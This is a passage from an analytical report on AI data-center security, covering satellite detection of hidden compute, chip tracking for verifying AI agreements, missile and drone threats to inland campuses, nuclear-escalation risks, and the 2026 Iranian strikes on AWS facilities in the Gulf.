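The other evidence for the limit is a test of Data Center Classifier, a program for recognising data centers in satellite images that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster. They do not give the sample size or explain how the program classifies an image.

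The sample included only those four sites below 10 MW, which is very little evidence. A program that recognised half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might have recognised a data center of 5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test cannot establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

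They also do not say how often the program mistakes another building for a data center. If it wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings in a nationwide search, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to check. By comparison, Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, which was probably an undercount. The 10 MW limit is a reasonable rule of thumb for recognising a data center in an image, but a weaker guide to the chance of finding one.

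### How many small sites would match the largest campus

Colossus 2, the largest known campus, has 1,246 MW of IT power and 1,475,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's latest figures. Matching it would take about 125 sites of 10 MW each with the same chips, or 148 sites of 10,000 H100e each. In August 2024, when Epoch AI put the largest campus at 80,000 H100e, eight sites of 10,000 H100e would have been enough. If the largest campus's capacity keeps doubling every seven months, matching it will take about 300 such sites by the middle of 2027.

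Each site needs a building, an electricity supply, a network connection and people to maintain it. If each had a 2% chance of discovery, independent of the others, the probability that all 125 would stay hidden is about 8% (0.98^125). However, discovering one site would expose less than 1% of the compute unless it led investigators to the others.

A secret project would not have to be as large as Colossus 2. Its owner could spread 100,000 H100e across ten sites if the work could be divided among them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers cannot rule out even a single hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if its owner is actively concealing it, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Epoch AI similarly says that the massive chillers at the largest sites are hard to hide.

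### Why less efficient chips are easier to see

Cooling depends on power, so how much compute fits under a 10 MW limit depends on which chips the site uses. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for five sites, including its August 2026 figures for Colossus 2.

| Site | Chips (estimated) | IT power (MW) | H100e | kW per H100e | H100e in 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 | 11,800 |
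| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 1.2 | 8,100 |
| VNET Bayin | Huawei 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 1.8 | 5,600 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei 910C and 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 | 4,800 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 5.3 | 1,900 |

Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same compute. Matching Colossus 2 with Horinger's mix of chips would take about 3.1 GW, or 310 sites of 10 MW each. That is more than the roughly 250 AI data centers that Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project counted in all of China.

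The Chinese figures, especially Zhangbei's, are less certain because Epoch AI infers which chips the sites contain. But the gap between Huawei and Nvidia is probably real and likely to last. Epoch notes that Huawei is limited to older, 5–7 nanometre-class manufacturing processes. Huawei plans to catch up mainly by stacking logic circuits, and the first such Ascend chip is not due until 2030.

Smuggling reduces this disadvantage. A Chinese company with smuggled B200s could match Horinger's compute using about 40% of the power, so it would need fewer chillers and a smaller substation.

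More efficient chips will also let more compute fit below the limit. Epoch forecasts that Google's fifth building in Omaha, due in 2028, will hold 401,000 H100e on 79 MW. At that efficiency, a 10 MW site would hold about 50,000 H100e, five times the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use. A treaty that set its limit in compute would become harder to enforce by satellite each time chips improved.

### Tunnels, the seabed and other people's buildings

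Putting a data center underground hides the building, but the site still draws electricity and releases the same amount of heat, and the digging produces spoil and traffic. Once the site is running, nearby sensors might pick up vibrations from its fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this kind of sensing especially useful for underground sites. Investigators can use it to confirm a suspected site but not to search a whole country, and the owner could dampen the vibrations.

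Tencent's data center in tunnels in Guizhou shows that a large company can put servers inside a hill, but it is poor evidence about whether such a site can be kept secret, because Tencent publicised it. The Emirati plan to put sensitive data centers inside mountains became public before construction, when people familiar with it spoke to Reuters. Tunnels can protect a site from weapons even if its location is known, so an underground site is not in itself a sign that its owner wants to hide it.

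The seabed is a better place to hide heat. Water carries it away without chillers or cooling towers, and there is no roof to photograph. A 10 MW module would warm about 2.5 cubic metres of seawater a second by 1 °C, and a current would soon dilute that heat. A 1 GW installation would warm about 250 cubic metres a second by the same amount, which is comparable to the flow of a large river. Underwater modules also need power and data cables to the shore, and ships to install and repair them.

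China has underwater data centers off Hainan and Shanghai, but these were publicized too. Nobody knows how quickly outsiders would have found them otherwise.

Existing industrial buildings can also hide a site. Colossus 1 began in a disused appliance factory, and the complex that grew from it now has about 770,000 processors, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. A factory already has a large roof and often a strong grid connection, so a new user may not attract attention, though Colossus 1's gas turbines in Memphis did. A 10 MW site that drew its power from the grid would have given its neighbours much less to notice.

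The simplest way to hide AI compute may be to rent space in a known data center. Speedmatrix, DayOne's blacklisted tenant, rented 18 MW, enough for about 12,000 H100s. That is well above the supposed limit of detection, but a satellite image would show only that the building is a data center, and nothing about this tenant.

Smuggled chips are the best real-world evidence that a large amount of compute can escape public notice. Outsiders have publicly located very little of the roughly 660,000 H100e that Epoch thinks smugglers took to China. Some of these chips may be in known buildings under another company's name. Their owners have apparently not needed tunnels or submarines to keep them out of public databases.

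### What chip records and informants add

Chip records put an upper limit on how much compute could be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten start from about 20.2 million chips worldwide, a total that seems to be in H100 equivalents. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in a general category for China, and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research could trace most of these and leave about a million unaccounted for.

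A million H100s would draw nearly 1.5 GW, more than Colossus 2, so chip records alone do not rule out a very large secret campus. But a campus that size would be much easier to see than a small one, so the records work best combined with satellite images. The records limit how many chips could be hidden, and the images make it unlikely that all of them are in one place.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centers. Few companies can make advanced chips. Only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Inspectors could in principle follow each new chip from the factory to a declared building. Chips that China makes for itself would be harder for foreigners to follow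 without its cooperation.

Future chips could also report roughly where they are. A server at a known location would send a message and time the reply, which the chip would sign with a secret digital key. Because no signal can travel faster than light does in the fibre, a reply after 2 milliseconds would mean the chip was at most about 200 km away by cable. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it arrive sooner. The main weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device and make the chip appear to be somewhere it was not.

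People can reveal things that neither images nor chip records show, such as who uses a site and for what. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts whistleblowers, national intelligence and staff interviews among its six main ways to verify an agreement, and satellite images only as a supplement. It says whistleblower programmes are relatively simple to set up, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A small site has fewer people who could talk. Even Abilene may need only about 100 people to run it, though many more helped build it.

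Commercial companies also leave a paper trail. When images are not enough, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search documents, which often give a more precise address. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* cites a company filing for investors that disclosed at least 220,000 additional processors and more than 400 MW of added power. Unlike a company that needs outside money, a military programme with a secret budget does not have to tell investors what it is building.

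Signals intelligence, which includes intercepting communications, is of limited use for recognising a training run, because the enormous amounts of data that the chips exchange during training stay on the site's internal network. Koopmanschap and Barten say that traffic with the outside is modest and intermittent, and that an operator could disconnect the training network from the outside altogether. Intercepted messages between officials, suppliers or builders might reveal much more, and disconnecting the network would not prevent that.

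### Why a known site is hard to hide again

A data center is much easier to keep secret from the start than to hide once it is known, because its owner cannot remove old satellite photographs, permits and news reports from other people's archives. If the site shuts down or changes, analysts know where to look and have earlier images to compare with new ones.

The owner can still move the chips. Someone watching trucks leave a known site would learn little about what they carried, and nobody could count the empty racks from space. But 100,000 H100s need about 147 MW of IT power, so the owner would need another site with that much electricity and cooling, or many smaller ones, and each would have to avoid notice. The chips would also be offline for a time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors count the chips at declared sites and install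 cameras to detect any removal.

### Claims about a secret complex near Beijing

The best-known suspected site is a military command center under construction about 20 miles southwest of Beijing. According to Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center*, the complex covers 1,500 acres, about ten times the size of the Pentagon, and military experts expect it to replace the army's existing command center in the Western Hills.

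In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that the military complex could also hide a very large AI data center. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) He points to the site's ample land, signs of underground construction and a military purpose that would explain heavy security. A nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council writing in a personal capacity, says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there and calls his check of the site preliminary and non-specialist.

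This evidence shows only that the Beijing complex could have room for a data center. Webster compares its 1,500 acres with 92 acres for Meta's campus in Louisiana, but 92 acres is probably the floor area of Meta's buildings, and the whole Louisiana site is larger than the Beijing complex. Many military bases also have enough land, guards and tunnels.

Releasing waste heat into a lake would be a poor way to hide a gigawatt data center. A lake's surface typically sheds about 30 watts per square metre for each degree of extra warmth, so 1 GW of heat would keep more than 3 square kilometres of water 10 °C warmer than normal. Landsat could easily detect that on a clear night, and the lake might not freeze in winter. A smaller data center would be easier to mask.

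Webster is right that a government running such a programme would try to hide the evidence. The lack of evidence therefore cannot count against his idea, but this gives no reason to believe it either. A campus with as much compute as Colossus 2 would also need about three-quarters of the roughly 2 million H100e thought to be in China, leaving little for companies known to be using chips there. A hidden site with 100,000 H100e would need only about 5% of the total and, with Horinger's chips, about 210 MW. National chip counts are too rough to rule out a site of that size anywhere in China, including near Beijing.

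## Whether distance from borders and coasts protects data centers

The largest AI campuses are too well known to hide, so they need other protection, and distance provides some at no extra cost to their owners. Many weapons cannot reach a site far from borders and coasts. The weapons that can reach it take longer to arrive and may have to pass more radars and interceptors on the way.

Abu Dhabi is a little over 200 km from the coast of Iran, and a ballistic missile covers that distance in about five minutes. A ballistic missile flying 8,000 km takes around half an hour. Most cruise missiles are slower, at roughly 900 km/h. After crossing a coast, a cruise missile would take about 33 minutes to reach a site 500 km inland and 73 minutes to reach a site 1,100 km inland. That time helps defenders only if they have detected the missile, and ground radars have difficulty detecting low-flying missiles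 beyond the horizon.

Warning of an attack protects people and software more than hardware. Staff can take shelter, and a company with a 100-gigabit-per-second line could copy a two-terabyte AI model to another city in under three minutes, but the chips have to stay where they are.

Extra layers of defence force an attacker to launch more missiles. If each layer stops half the missiles that enter it, an attacker who wants four to get through must launch eight against a site with one layer and 32 against a site with three. The real advantage is usually smaller, because the same jamming or flood of decoys can defeat several layers at once. Distance adds no layers if a country defends only its coast, because a missile that gets past the coast meets no further defences.

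### How far inland the main sites are

The table covers nine towns with large AI campuses or official Chinese clusters. It gives straight-line distances, calculated from the towns' positions on a map and rounded to about 100 km. The Great Lakes do not count as coast.

| Town | Nearest sea coast (km, arithmetic) | Nearest land border (km, arithmetic) | Country across that border |
|---|---|---|---|
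| New Carlisle, Indiana | 900 | 300 | Canada |
| Memphis, Tennessee | 500 | 1,000 | Canada |
| Abilene, Texas | 500 | 300 | Mexico |
| Zhongwei, Ningxia | 1,100 | 500 | Mongolia |
| Guiyang, Guizhou | 600 | 400 | Vietnam |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 400–500 | 300 | Mongolia |
| Wuhu, Anhui | 300 | 1,100 | North Korea |
| Abu Dhabi, UAE | 0 | 100 | Oman |
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 0 | 0 | Singapore (across a narrow strait) |

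Sites described as inland vary widely in their distance from the sea. Ulanqab is on remote grassland but is about as close to the sea as Memphis or Abilene. Zhongwei is more than twice as far from the sea as Ulanqab. Wuhu belongs to the same national programme as both, but it is only 300 km from the coast.

How much a nearby border exposes a data center depends partly on the country across it. New Carlisle is 300 km from Canada, which runs a joint air defence command with the United States, so the town would have more warning of an attack from the north. China's neighbour Mongolia lies between China and Russia and hosts no American forces. Distance to the nearest coast can also be misleading, because an enemy fleet may not be able to approach that coast safely.

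How much distance protects a data center depends on who might attack it. Johor Bahru and Abu Dhabi are both on the coast. Iran has publicly named Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, as a potential target. Johor Bahru is about 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, well within range of some Chinese missiles, but China has little reason to attack a place where its own companies probably rent compute.

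### What the United States could reach in China

The next table compares what each country could use to strike the other's interior. "Continental United States" here means the 48 adjoining states. The American ranges come from US armed services publications. The Chinese ranges come from the Department of War's latest annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025).

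| Weapon class | United States, towards China's interior | China, towards the continental United States |
|---|---|---|
| Very long-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads | None in service | DF-27: 5,000–8,000 km |
| Bombers | B-2: about 9,600 km of flight without refuelling; B-52: about 14,000 km | H-6: 4,000–5,500 km from its base, including the range of its missiles |
| Cruise missiles on ships and submarines | Tomahawk: about 1,600 km | None listed |
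| Shorter-range missiles on land | Tomahawk, from launchers in the Philippines: about 1,600 km | Up to 4,000 km, but from Chinese territory |

The American bomber figures give the total distance an aircraft can fly, while the Chinese figure gives how far from its base the H-6 can strike a target and still return. Without refuelling, a B-2 that has to return could fly out only about 4,800 km, which is within the span of figures given for the H-6. The American advantage comes mainly from several hundred tanker aircraft and from bases in allied countries.

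The Tomahawk's range of 1,600 km is greater than the distance from the coast to any Chinese town in the first table, so an American ship close to the coast would have China's western hubs within range. But that ship would be exposed to Chinese strikes, which the Department of War estimates would probably be effective within 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800 to 3,700 km) of the mainland. A ship that stayed outside even the nearer limit could not hit the coast with a Tomahawk, let alone a town 1,000 km inland.

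The missiles that threaten ships in the western Pacific therefore provide much of the protection for China's interior by keeping those ships farther away. Submarines can come closer because they are harder to find, but each carries a limited number of missiles and has to return to port for more.

The US Army has had missile launchers in the Philippines since 2024. Tomahawks fired from them could reach parts of southern and eastern China but not the northwest. The Army's hypersonic missile, Dark Eagle, has a published range of about 2,800 km but has been slow to enter service. Bombers are probably the main conventional threat to the most remote Chinese hubs.

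Weapon stocks also limit long-range strikes on data centers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) argued in August that the American arsenal was so depleted that it could no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The report advocates rebuilding the arsenal, so it may overstate the shortage. Even if it does, commanders in a war over Taiwan would want the same long-range missiles to hit ships, airfields and radars. Losing a data center might not affect the fighting for months, so data centers would be a low priority unless leaders believed that AI would decide the war.

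### The bomber raid on Iran

Being deep inside a large country was not enough to protect Iran's nuclear sites from American bombers. On 22 June 2025, in the clearest recent demonstration of American range, seven B-2s flew for about 18 hours from Missouri to central Iran, refuelling in the air, and bombed sites hundreds of kilometres from the Persian Gulf before flying home.

The raid is poor evidence about how the same aircraft would fare over China. Israel had spent nine days attacking Iran's air defences before the bombers arrived, and the Pentagon said Iran did not fire at the bombers. More than 125 American aircraft took part. A similar force sent towards China would face a much larger, more modern air defence system that was still intact. China could also attack the airfields and tankers that the bombers would depend on, which Iran did not manage to do.

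The operation also covered only three sites, and it took seven of America's 19 B-2s. China has more than 250 AI data centers by Strider's count. A few bombers might be able to damage a handful of large campuses, but they could not quickly disable compute spread over hundreds of buildings.

### What China could reach in the continental United States

For most of the missile age, only nuclear weapons could reach the American interior from China. Andrew Erickson, a professor at the US Naval War College, argues in *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* (2025) that this has changed. He says China is the first country publicly assessed to have fielded a conventionally armed intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the DF-27. Its maximum stated range of 8,000 km covers Alaska, Hawaii and parts of the continental United States.

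Those parts are in the northwest, which is closest to China. The five largest American AI campuses are all in the South and Midwest, about 9,000 km or more from the nearest Chinese territory (arithmetic), which is beyond the DF-27's published range.

The margin is only about 1,000 km, and the missile's range is uncertain. The Department of War estimates it at 5,000 to 8,000 km, but its report does not explain the spread. Erickson notes that the missile has versions with different roles, including one for attacking ships. The Pentagon report also covers developments only up to the start of 2025, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report*. A longer-range version could put the Midwest within reach.

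Nearly all of China's other conventional missiles are meant for targets closer to China. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that American military intelligence counts 900 short-range missiles, 1,300 medium-range missiles and 300 ground-launched cruise missiles. According to the Pentagon's chart, none of these classes has a range above 2,000 km, so they could hit American bases in Japan but nothing in the United States. The report describes the island chain from Japan to the Malay Peninsula as the current focus of China's military.

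The continental United States is nearly 7,000 km from Chinese bases at the closest point, well beyond the H-6 bomber's maximum reach of 5,500 km. But bombers can also fly from bases in other countries. In July 2024, Chinese and Russian bombers flew together into the air defence identification zone off Alaska for the first time, reportedly from a Russian base. Aircraft are expected to identify themselves in this zone, which extends well beyond national airspace. American and Canadian fighters intercepted the bombers.

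China is also developing a stealth bomber, the H-20, which is not on the Pentagon's chart of weapons in service. In March, The Washington Times (2026) gave its range as about 6,000 miles (9,700 km) and quoted a description of it as "intended to hold the continental United States at risk". If that range is the total distance it can fly, it could travel only about 4,800 km from its base and return without refuelling. It would then need tankers, long-range missiles or a foreign airfield to threaten the continental United States.

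Submarines are the largest uncertainty. Earlier editions of the Pentagon report predicted that Chinese submarines would soon carry land-attack cruise missiles, but the 2025 chart lists no such weapon. China's ground-launched cruise missiles have a range of 1,500 to 2,000 km. If a submarine carried a similar missile close to the American coast, the missile could reach Memphis, 500 km inland, and New Carlisle, 900 km inland. The safety of data centers in the American interior therefore depends heavily on the US Navy's ability to find submarines before they come close.

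China also has no bases near the United States from which to use its shorter-range weapons. Its known foreign military facilities are in Djibouti and Cambodia. The Department of War says that Beijing has probably considered 20 other countries for military facilities, including Cuba and the UAE. A base in Cuba would matter a great deal because Cuba is so close to the United States, but considering a location falls far short of stationing missiles there, and Washington would very likely object.

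Distance protects the continental United States from a Chinese conventional attack better than it protects western China from an American one. The oceans and America's network of allies probably account for more of this difference than each site's distance from its own coast. Distance offers no protection from cyberattacks. The Department of War's report devotes much more space to them than to the DF-27, and says that China could disrupt parts of American civilian infrastructure for days or weeks.

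### Air and missile defence

The United States has few defences against missiles aimed at its own territory. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California designed to destroy ICBM warheads in space, which are meant to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea. If defenders fired four at each incoming missile, a common planning assumption, they would run out after 11 missiles, while China has about 400 ICBMs.

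Protection from cruise missiles is even weaker. Fighters are on alert around the country, but Washington is the only American metropolitan area known to have permanent ground-based air defences. American commanders have warned for years that the ageing radars in the far north cannot reliably detect modern cruise missiles. The interception off Alaska in 2024 showed that American and Canadian forces can find large, conventional bombers in peacetime, which is much easier than detecting cruise missiles.

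Golden Dome is President Trump's plan to close these gaps. He ordered work on it in January 2025. It is meant to protect the whole country from ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, including China's and Russia's. Its most ambitious part is a network of interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles soon after launch.

In May 2025 Trump said that Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and be fully operational before he left office in January 2029. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that orbiting interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a system able to stop only one or two North Korean missiles. A satellite in low orbit is out of range of any given launch site most of the time, so a country needs many of them to keep a few in range. No public evidence suggests that Golden Dome protects any data center today.

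Golden Dome is named after Israel's Iron Dome, but the continental United States has about 350 times Israel's area. Protecting a few important places would be far easier than protecting the whole country. A Patriot air defence battery with its missiles costs about $1.1 billion, less than 4% of the $30 billion that Reuters gives for the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE. Cost would therefore not rule out putting one beside a very large campus.

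A shortage of interceptors might keep a company from defending its data centers with a Patriot battery. In June 2025, American forces defending Israel reportedly used 100 to 150 interceptors from THAAD, a more advanced system, or perhaps a quarter of the total stock. A company could pay for a Patriot battery and still wait years for missiles, because military bases and allied governments would get them first. A battery also protects only a limited area, so it would not replace a national system.

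China has more extensive defences against aircraft and cruise missiles. The Pentagon's 2024 report described a "robust and redundant" network of radars, fighters and surface-to-air missiles over China's land area and up to 300 nautical miles (about 560 km) from its coast. An aircraft heading for the interior would have to get through or around that network before it had flown most of the inland distance.

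Newer Chinese equipment extends this protection. China revealed two long-range radars in November 2024 and has flown a new early-warning aircraft. In 2024 it also displayed the HQ-19, a ground-based system for shooting down ballistic missiles. The Department of War says the HQ-19 may also be able to intercept hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre on their way to the target. For protecting the interior, the HQ-19 matters less than defences against stealth bombers and low-flying cruise missiles, because the United States has no conventional ballistic missile that could reach most of the interior. It is hard to judge from outside how well China's defences against those bombers and cruise missiles would work.

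China's armed forces have not fought a war for decades, and corruption has left them with some faulty equipment, including missile silo lids that did not work properly. This does not show that the air defences are faulty too, but some radars and launchers may not perform as advertised. Public sources do not show whether China has placed any air defences specifically to protect its inland data centers. Its national network may have gaps in sparsely populated regions, where there was little to defend before the data centers were built.

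### Drones launched from nearby

All these comparisons assume that the weapon is launched from outside the country. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia. One of the bases was more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The drones were launched near their targets, so they avoided the border defences, and Russia's size did not protect its aircraft. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around ten of those destroyed. Israel also used drones hidden inside Iran when it attacked that country later that month.

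These attacks greatly weaken the argument that a site is safe because it is far inland. Long-range radars are used to detect aircraft and missiles coming from abroad, and may miss a small drone launched within a few kilometres of its target. A launch that close cuts the warning time from an hour to a minute or two. The attacker also does not need a bomber or submarine, so the danger is not limited to the few countries that have them.

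However, the Ukrainian operation reportedly took 18 months to prepare, and Russia had left its valuable aircraft in the open. Small drones carry small explosive charges, which may do less damage to a large building than to a fuelled aircraft. The disruption to a data center would depend on how fragile the site was. An attacker would also need people inside the country, who might be caught. China watches its population closely and tightly restricts drone flights, which should make such an operation harder there than in the United States, though Russia's security services failed to stop Ukraine's.

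Drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights in December 2023, and the military has never publicly identified who was flying them. If a major air base could not stop the flights, an ordinary data center would probably do no better. Federal law generally prevents private companies from shooting down or jamming drones, so a data center's owner can install sensors but has to rely on the authorities to stop the drones.

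Protection against this threat depends on local measures such as guards, drone detectors, barriers and police who can respond quickly. A remote location helps a little if it makes strangers easier to notice, but the police may also have farther to come.

### Missile silos in the same provinces

China could mistake a deep strike on its territory for the start of a nuclear attack, because some provinces with inland data centers also contain nuclear missiles. In 2021 independent researchers used satellite images to identify three large new missile silo fields in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia. Gansu and Inner Mongolia each have a national computing hub, and Chongqing's government wants companies to build AI clusters in Xinjiang.

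Some of these places are far apart even though they are in the same province. Gansu's silo field is about 1,100 km from Qingyang, where the hub's data centers are (arithmetic). The Gansu plant where China is expanding its capacity to process nuclear fuel is also far to the west of Qingyang. The distances are much shorter in Inner Mongolia, where the silo field is about 300 km from Hohhot and 400 km from Ulanqab (arithmetic), less than half an hour's flight for a bomber. The overlap is likely to grow, since most of China's planned data center capacity is in the north and northwest.

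The silos hold, or will hold, a large part of China's nuclear force. The Department of War says China has probably loaded more than 100 of them with solid-fuel missiles, which can launch quickly. Adm. Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said China plans 320 silos for these DF-31 missiles and up to 50 for an older liquid-fuelled type, according to The Washington Times.

China is also preparing to launch its missiles before enemy warheads land, which the Pentagon calls an early warning counterstrike. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of its launch and alert a command center within three or four minutes. Large ground radars then help confirm the launch. In December 2024 China practised launching several ICBMs in quick succession, as such a response would require. This system makes China's missiles harder to destroy on the ground, but it leaves leaders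 only minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

A conventional attack on a data center could confuse that decision. The B-2 and many B-52s can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and an observer on the ground cannot tell which is on board. Bombers flying to a data center near Hohhot might appear to be heading for the silos. An attacker might also disable radars or communications to protect its aircraft, and China could lose part of its nuclear warning system. Beijing promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but its leaders would not think they were breaking that promise if they believed a nuclear attack had already begun.

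China might not make this mistake. A few bombers could not destroy more than 300 silos, so such a small attack would make little sense as an attempt to disarm China. The satellites, which pick up the heat of rocket launches, would detect no ICBM launches. American leaders could also tell Beijing what they were doing, although Chinese leaders might not believe them in the middle of a war. The danger is probably greatest if the strike on a data center is one of many and China has already lost some of its radars and command posts. It would be much lower after a single strike.

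Chinese missiles fired at the United States would create the same problem. Erickson (2026), in *Quoted in Washington Times Article*, notes that the DF-27 can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. American satellites would detect its launch but could not identify the warhead. A president would have less than half an hour to decide whether a missile heading for the United States was nuclear, and the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Some American data centers are also near nuclear forces. The headquarters of Strategic Command is just outside Omaha, where Google has a large AI campus.

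The risk of nuclear war may protect these places better than distance does, because a cautious attacker would avoid any strike that could be mistaken for the start of a nuclear attack. This protection depends on the attacker being cautious, and if the other side misreads a strike anyway, the result could be nuclear war. Data centers in Abu Dhabi and Johor lack this protection. Neither the UAE nor Malaysia has nuclear weapons or hosts another country's, so an attacker would have much less fear that a strike there would be misread.

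## What the 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers damaged

Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf several times between March and July 2026, and these attacks are the best public evidence of what happens when weapons hit a large commercial data center. Amazon's were probably the first big cloud company's data centers to be targeted in a war. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers* says they may have been the first data centers of any kind to be targeted, but Microsoft reported in 2022 that a Russian cruise missile had hit a Ukrainian government data center.

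### The first strikes

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, and Iran sent drones at its Gulf neighbours the next day. The most detailed record of the damage is the public outage log of AWS, Amazon's cloud division. At about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March, "objects" struck an AWS data center in the UAE and started a fire. At about 10 am on 2 March, AWS noticed a failure in Bahrain, and a few minutes later it began investigating a similar failure at a second group of data centers in the UAE. It was still 1 March on the American west coast, which probably explains why many accounts give that date for all three incidents.

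At first the log recorded only a "localized power issue". Late on 2 March AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another drone had damaged a facility in Bahrain by striking nearby. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) also report three damaged facilities.

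The strikes damaged three sites, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, not four as some reports say. ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026), for example, counts three in the UAE and one in Bahrain, but mentions only two direct hits in the UAE. Its figure of three for the UAE may be the total for both countries.

AWS divides each of its regions, such as the UAE, into at least three availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centers, far enough from the other zones that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the rest. AP reports that all the zones in a region are within 100 km of each other. The first strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and one of the three in Bahrain.

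In the UAE, a strike on one facility disabled most of an AWS zone. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told AP that when one data center fails, others in the same zone can normally take over. AWS does not publish how many buildings each zone has, so outsiders cannot tell whether the others also failed or were too few to take over.

### Structural damage, lost power and water

AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, at some sites, water damage from firefighting. It did not say how much each contributed to the outage.

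The loss of power is the best-explained part of the damage. At the first site in the UAE, the fire department shut off both the electricity supply and the backup generators because it needed the building to be without electricity while it put out the fire. Five hours after the strike, AWS was still waiting for permission to switch the power back on.

Much less information is available about the other damage. AWS said the sites needed repairs to their buildings, cooling and power systems, but did not say how many servers the fire or water had ruined. On 2 March it expected recovery to take "at least a day". The sites were still out of service months later, so the physical damage was probably much worse than the power cut.

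### How long the services took to recover

After the first strike, AWS moved most of its services to the two working zones in under three hours. Its main file storage service, which can survive the loss of one zone, kept working normally. When the second zone failed, the remaining one could not support the whole region. The table shows how the main UAE services recovered, with times measured from the second failure.

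| Service in the UAE | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Control website for customers | Partly back after about 16 hours, mostly working after about 27 |
| Storage of new files | Customers could retrieve newly stored files after about 31 hours |
| Files stored before the attack | Full access depended on repairing the buildings |
| DynamoDB, a database service | Errors still frequent on 3 March, no recovery date published |
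| Renting new virtual servers | Still restricted on 3 March |

AWS fixed some services quickly with software changes, but full access to the older files had to wait for building repairs. After 3 March it sent most updates to customers privately, so little public information is available from then on. In June, MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a log kept by a database company that runs on AWS, still listed significant problems in the UAE.

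A September count of restored services makes the recovery look slightly better than it was. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, reports that more than 130 services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and that AWS had restored five in each. The AWS log lists the same five for both regions: the control website and four networking services that AWS runs worldwide, so their return does not show that any damaged building was working again.

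The outage interrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery in the region. AP calls the disruption localised and limited, while *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes regional and global effects. The AWS log fits AP's description better, because nearly all the services listed in the log were in the two damaged regions. MongoDB also expected little or no effect on customers who kept working copies of their databases elsewhere.

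### Later strikes and threats

Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again in late March, though Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (2026) notes that nobody had confirmed a direct hit.

Iran struck again on 1 April. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that Bahrain's interior ministry described a fire at a company's facility but did not name the company. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain, causes temporary disruption* (2026) called the interruption temporary, but MongoDB logged its Bahrain systems as not operational from that day. AWS later said the loss of a second zone in April had made the whole region unavailable.

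In July, Iran attacked two sites in Bahrain, this time reportedly with cruise missiles. One was at Zallaq, and the other, at Askar, belongs to the telecom company Batelco and houses AWS equipment. ICT Business reports that ACLED, which records armed conflicts, dates the strikes on Askar to 18 and 21 July and the last strike on Zallaq to 24 July. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain.

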